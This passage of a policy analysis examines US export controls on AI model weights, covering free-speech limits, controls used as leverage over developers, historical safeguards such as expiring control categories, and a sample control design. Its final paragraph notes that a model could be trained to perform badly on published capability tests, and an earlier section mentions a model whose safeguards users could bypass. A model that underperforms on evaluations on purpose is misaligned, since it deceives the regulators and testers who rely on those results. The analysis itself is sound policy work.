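Rozenshtein, the law professor who also wrote about the June letter, relies on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), where he argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. By contrast, a Lawfare article argues that language models are made from expression and model it, so they have a strong claim to count as pure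 speech. If courts accepted that claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and proposes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system if it later decided that weights were speech.

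*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, set out the usual protections for speech that requires a license. The licensing office must decide within a short, fixed time, and if it refuses a license, it must promptly go to court and prove its case. The Ninth Circuit found that the encryption rules failed this standard. BIS's present system would probably fail too, because companies wait a long time for decisions and Congress has left the courts little power to review them.

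If courts treated weights as speech with a practical function, they would apply a looser test than strict scrutiny, but the government would still have to show that its control reduced a real harm, as the Sixth Circuit held in the Junger case. Officials could struggle to show this for an American open model if a comparable Chinese one were already online. They would have a better case if the American model were months ahead in helping with cyberattacks.

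The free-speech argument is strongest for a developer who wants to publish to the world and weakest for one who sells a private copy to a single foreign customer. The American entry covered private copies and exempted published ones, so it mostly avoided this objection. A rule that extended controls to open weights would face it directly, which makes expansion harder than the loophole argument implies.

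### Export controls as leverage

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He spoke the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force where he is a vice chair. He cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model whose safeguards users could bypass.

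Officials had described the June letter in similar terms at the time. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix the flaw (ANI, *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

A reasonable defense of this is that getting a developer to repair a model that can help attackers abroad protects national security, and the letter did lead to promises of testing before release. But the requirement ended when the company's conduct satisfied the government, although the foreign threat had not changed in those weeks. Congress had passed no law letting officials order an American company to withdraw an unsafe model from American customers, yet the letter had that effect.

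Most of the replies came before Michael spoke. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now thought his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The executives have a commercial interest in light rules, but their complaint about unpredictability has some force because a letter, unlike a published threshold, gives no warning. Cody adds that the letter gave OpenAI an advantage and took a useful tool away from American defenders.

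Michael's encryption precedent supports his argument less than he suggests. The government did use export permission to push companies toward key recovery, but it gave up within about two years, partly because foreign firms could supply alternatives. As open models improve, export leverage over AI developers may weaken in the same way. That leverage is considerable for now, because closed developers earn money abroad, employ many foreign engineers and often hold government contracts. A control of this kind disappears from the regulations as soon as a company complies, so counting list entries would not show how often officials had threatened one.

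### The nearest past case

Model weights resemble encryption more than any other past case. Both are information that anyone can copy, both have a large civilian market, and both have forced the government to deal with publication, free speech and foreign suppliers. The resemblance is close for open weights, and it suggests that a control on them would last only until ordinary businesses depended on the models, as many already do.

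The comparison with encryption fails for closed weights. A graduate student could write a strong encryption program, but training a leading model takes thousands of export-controlled chips. Customers needed their own copies of encryption programs, whereas a developer can sell the use of a model and keep the weights. A good cipher also stays secure for decades, while a model can lose its lead in two months. This helps controls on weights in one respect, because they don't have to hold for long to serve their purpose.

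The compute threshold descends from the old export limits on computers, which technology also kept overtaking. Manufacturers pressed presidents to raise those limits because the limits were about to cover ordinary exports. Developers who do not export weights would have little reason to ask for a higher threshold, so an outdated one might stay in place for years.

Lewis, who is generally critical of export controls, counts those on designs for military jet engine components among the few successes, because they protected the know-how for making the components. As with closed weights, the companies that own these designs also want to keep them secret. But a rival who steals an engine design still needs years of practice and special materials to build the engine, whereas a rival who steals weights needs only enough chips to run them. Preventing the use of stolen weights would therefore depend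 mostly on chip controls.

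## Which safeguards have kept control lists narrow?

The safeguard with the best record is a short expiry date on an individual control. Since 2012, BIS has had a temporary category whose entries lapse unless officials act, and three of the five items known to have passed through it appear to have lapsed. An expiry date on the whole export control law was much less effective, because presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers.

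### Expiry dates on the law

For most of their history, US peacetime export controls were supposed to be temporary. Congress renewed the Export Control Act of 1949 seven times by 1965, mostly without changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. The expiry dates forced Congress to review the law regularly, but the outcome depended on politics. In 1969, as tension with Moscow eased, Congress replaced the act with one that gave more weight to trade. In 1979, as relations worsened, it endorsed controls on know-how.

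The 1979 act had an expiry date too, and the United States Code's section *Termination date* (2014) lists at least eight laws that amended it between 1983 and 2000. After the act lapsed in August 1994, President Clinton continued the controls for six years under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress revived the 1979 act in November 2000, but only for nine months. President Bush signed a new emergency order three days before the act expired again, and that order was the legal basis for the controls for the next 17 years.

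Exporters still needed the same licenses during the lapses, so the controls did not shrink. The lapses also put little pressure on Congress to agree on a new law. In September 2001 the Senate passed a bill by 85 votes to 14. One House committee attached 35 amendments to its version, another amended it further, and the full House never voted on it. Some critics thought the emergency powers left the controls open to legal challenge, but that concern did not produce a deal.

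The 2018 act has no expiry date, so controls on model weights under it could last indefinitely. An expiry clause in the statute would help only if Congress also barred presidents from reviving the controls by emergency order.

### One year by default

BIS created 0Y521 in April 2012 as a temporary category for items that seem to need control but fit no existing entry (Federal Register, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, 2012). If the State and Defense departments agree, BIS can require a license to send such an item to any country except Canada.

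After a year, an item in the 0Y521 series becomes EAR99, the label for items not on any list, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moves it to a permanent entry or extends the control. BIS can extend the control for up to two more years, one year at a time, but only if the United States has proposed it to a multilateral group. After that, the head of BIS must find that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

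Controls on two of the five known items became permanent after other governments agreed to control those items too. Wassenaar's members adopted the US proposal to control software and know-how for folding aircraft wings, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, agreed in June 2017 to control lithium targets for making tritium, which is used in many nuclear weapons.

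The other three items seem to have lapsed:

- **Biosensors:** BIS began to control them in March 2013 and proposed the control to the Australia Group, which declined. The control ended a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014).
- **An epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging:** The control began in November 2015 and was due to end a year later.
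- **Software that trains neural networks to find objects in aerial and satellite images:** BIS extended this control twice, until January 2023, while it waited for Wassenaar to consider the proposal.

CustomsMobile's copy of the official table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, showed no later extension for the epoxy or the software when checked in June 2026. It still listed both long after their end dates, so counting its rows would overstate the number of controls in force.

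An item in this category drops off the list if officials do nothing, whereas other items stay until somebody persuades officials to remove them. But five narrow items are a small sample, and they had few sellers or buyers. Officials might try harder to keep a control they considered central to the rivalry with China.

In June 2026, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS use this category for AI models, which would have given those controls an expiry date. If BIS had put model weights there in January 2025, the control would have ended by January 2026 without anyone deciding to end it. Instead, entry 4E091 stayed on the control list for 18 months after its enforcement date.

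### Tests of foreign availability

Congress first recommended in 1969 that officials consider foreign availability in licensing decisions, and it wrote a strict definition of the term into the 1979 act. In 1985 it limited the Commerce Department's power to refuse licenses for goods when comparable ones were available abroad, and in 1988 it called for more attention to foreign availability, according to Wallerstein and Snyder. Congress probably would not have needed to keep strengthening the requirement if officials had been applying it effectively.

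It is unclear how many items the foreign availability test removed from the control list. The test did not determine whether encryption or satellites stayed controlled, and GAO found little evidence of the foreign competition that officials cited when they raised the computer limits. Officials who both write the controls and judge foreign availability can usually find support for what they already want to do.

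Officials would have less room for judgment with model weights, because anyone can download an open model and compare it with a closed one on the same tests. Quantity would also matter less, because a single published model can supply every buyer who has the chips to run it, whereas a few foreign machine tools do not make a control on machine tools pointless. The exemption in 4E091 for closed models weaker than the best open one was a test of this kind.

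### Reviews and fresh starts

COCOM's regular reviews often left old items in place. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 1990 aimed to prevent this on the American list. According to McLaughlin, it would have emptied the list and let officials put back only the items they could justify. They would have had to finish by October 1992 and repeat this every two years. A Senate committee preferred to write into law the cuts that the president and COCOM had already announced, and the House plan never became law.

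British officials wanted COCOM to start again from nothing too, but as a single exercise. They explained their approach in the spring of 1990 to a visiting delegation, whose notes are in the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. A defense official proposed three questions for each candidate item:

1. Is the technology static?
2. Can governments control it?
3. Is it available from countries that do not control it?

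The official added that the lists had expanded because COCOM's entries had become more technically detailed over the years. The same delegation heard that automatic expiry dates were dangerous and that the old lists had to stay in force until the new one was ready. COCOM's much shorter Core List followed in 1991.

The three questions show why closed and open weights need different treatment. AI models change quickly, whoever makes them. Governments can control closed weights, at least while the developer keeps them secret, but they can't control weights that are already public. The answer to the third question changes every few months as open models catch up with closed ones.

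Officials can also make the threshold adjust automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest training run so far. If that run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run then tripled in a year, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Such a limit is a reasonable way to decide which models to test but a poor way to decide which to control, because it can lift controls on a model that is still dangerous.

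### Agreement among allies

The need for multilateral agreement has blocked efforts both to widen and to narrow controls. In COCOM and the missile regime, it kept existing rules in place. British officials still defended unanimity in 1990 because they thought only consensus kept competition among members fair. A senior French official also wanted members to agree on the new list by consensus, although he did not see how COCOM could really change if one country could block 16 others.

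Under the temporary US category, the United States can impose a control alone but may need its allies' agreement to keep it. The Australia Group's refusal to agree was enough to end the biosensor control.

But a group may fail to adopt a control for reasons other than disagreement. Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its members had little time in 2021 to consider the American proposal on image-analysis software. Russia can also block any proposal. CSIS found that Wassenaar adopted far fewer new or revised controls after the 2018 act gave BIS a mandate to act alone, and that in 2024 the United States and some allies began to coordinate controls as "Wassenaar Minus One".

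A smaller group can decide faster, but like-minded governments are less likely to stop one another from controlling too much. For model weights, a group without China would leave out the country with the strongest open models. The group's members could still refuse to endorse a control they thought mainly protected American companies.

### Comments, letters and courts

According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the 1949 act gave officials wide discretion over what to control and made their rules largely exempt from public comment and "virtually immune from judicial review". The 2018 act keeps both exemptions.

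BIS can still ask for public comments, which have changed rules most when it asked before a rule took effect. Comments from security researchers stopped the 2015 proposal on intrusion software. Comments on the 2022 chip rule, which was already in force, led to smaller changes, such as an exemption for most gaming chips. The remote access rule of November 2026 took effect on the day it was published, and companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster.

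The bureau usually defends not giving advance notice by arguing that companies would rush orders through before a control began. That is a good reason for chips, which buyers can stockpile, but a much weaker one for closed weights, because their developers rarely want to send anyone a copy. It would be stronger for open weights than for chips, since a developer who heard of a coming control could publish the model first and nobody could recall it.

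BIS can send a letter to a single company without public comment. One possible safeguard is for each letter to lapse after, say, 90 days unless BIS replaces it with a published rule. A 90-day limit would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the government lifted the last of the restrictions after 18 days. Only a stricter rule on when BIS may send such letters would have helped.

Despite the limits on court review, companies can argue that a control violates the Constitution or that officials exceeded their legal powers. But exporters rarely sue an agency whose licenses they need, so outsiders such as Bernstein, Junger and Anthropic's customer have brought the main cases. Congress could have courts decide narrow questions that do not require judging how dangerous a model is, such as whether it meets the published criteria and whether BIS has met its deadlines.

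### Controls that end too soon

Any of these safeguards can also remove a control that is still needed. COCOM's cuts of July 1990 briefly lifted controls on a type of furnace that Iraq was about to receive. Many officials in the early 1980s thought that loosening controls in the previous decade had been a serious mistake. Senator Henry Jackson said in 1982 that there was "no longer doubt that our technology has materially aided Soviet expansion". Wallerstein and Snyder found the evidence of leaks compelling. But the CIA's deputy director testified that year that the Soviets were concentrating on illegal trade and on collecting secrets from companies, which a longer list would have done little to stop.

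A control with an expiry date also ends whether or not the danger has passed. Nothing in the record suggests that officials had found the image-analysis software harmless by January 2023. Controls can lapse by oversight too. The one-year control on tritium targets expired in August 2017, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not issue the permanent entry until April 2018, in *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018). The published history of the table shows no extension between those dates, so this equipment for making nuclear weapons material may have had no list-based control for about eight months.

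A threshold can miss a real threat as well, as the 10²⁶ limit would probably have missed GPT-5.

For model weights, acting too late would usually be a worse mistake than imposing an unnecessary control. A government cannot recall a copy that has already gone abroad, whereas an unnecessary control on closed weights would block few sales. That is a reason to adopt a narrow control early and make it easy to end. The reason is weaker if officials use the control as leverage over developers, because the control can then do harm even if it blocks no sales.

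### A weight control with these safeguards

Suppose BIS had put the following control into force on July 1, 2025:

1. **Scope:** It covers copies of closed weights sent abroad. It does not cover published weights or remote use.
2. **Testing:** Officials test every closed model trained with at least a tenth of the operations used in the largest known run.
3. **Control:** A tested model needs a license only if it beats the best open-weight model on published tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The requirement ends when an open model matches it.
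4. **Licensing:** Transfers to the 18 partner countries named in the 2025 rule need no license. For other countries, BIS decides within 30 days.
5. **Expiry:** The control ends after a year. BIS can renew it twice if it publishes evidence that closed models are still ahead. After three years it also needs the agreement of most of the 18 partners.
6. **Procedure:** BIS takes comments for 60 days before the control starts, and courts can check whether a model meets the criteria.

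The table estimates what this control would have covered and compares that with what 4E091 would have covered if BIS had enforced it. Comparable scores on cyber and biological tests are not available for all these models, so the table uses general capability scores instead.

| Model | Training operations | Second half of 2025 | 2026 | Entry 4E091, if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Free from early 2026, when Kimi K2.5 roughly matched it | Covered until the repeal in November 2026 |
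| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Free once a stronger open model than Kimi K2.5 came out | Never covered |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Not yet released | Never covered | Never covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | Unpublished | Not yet released | Covered for 64 days | Probably covered until the repeal |

Because Grok 4's training run was the largest known, the testing threshold in 2025 would have been 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Officials would therefore have tested GPT-5, which 4E091 did not cover. They would also have freed Grok 4 from control about ten months before the repeal of 4E091 did.

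The 30-day limit on licensing matters because controls would last so briefly. At the waiting times many companies now report, controls on Fable 5.1 would have ended long before BIS decided on a license application. Real cyber tests would probably have kept it under control for longer, since open models trail further behind on those tasks.

The number of models covered at any time would depend on how quickly open models caught up. Kumar and Manning forecast that officials would test about 15 models a year. If all of them were closed and ahead of the best open model, and each stayed ahead for four months, the control would cover 15 × 4/12, or about five, at once. If open developers stopped publishing strong models and the lead grew to a year, it would cover about 15 at once.

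BIS could probably have justified a renewal in July 2026, because closed models were then about four months ahead on average. The control would not have authorized the June letter to Anthropic, which concerned remote use.

Testing is the weakest part of the design. Developers rarely publish how many operations they used, so BIS would have to require them to report it. A company could also train its model to do badly on the published tests, and a small developer with very efficient methods could build a dangerous closed model below the testing threshold. BIS could keep some test questions secret and test smaller models when it had specific grounds for concern, but both steps would give officials back some of the discretion the safeguards were meant to limit.
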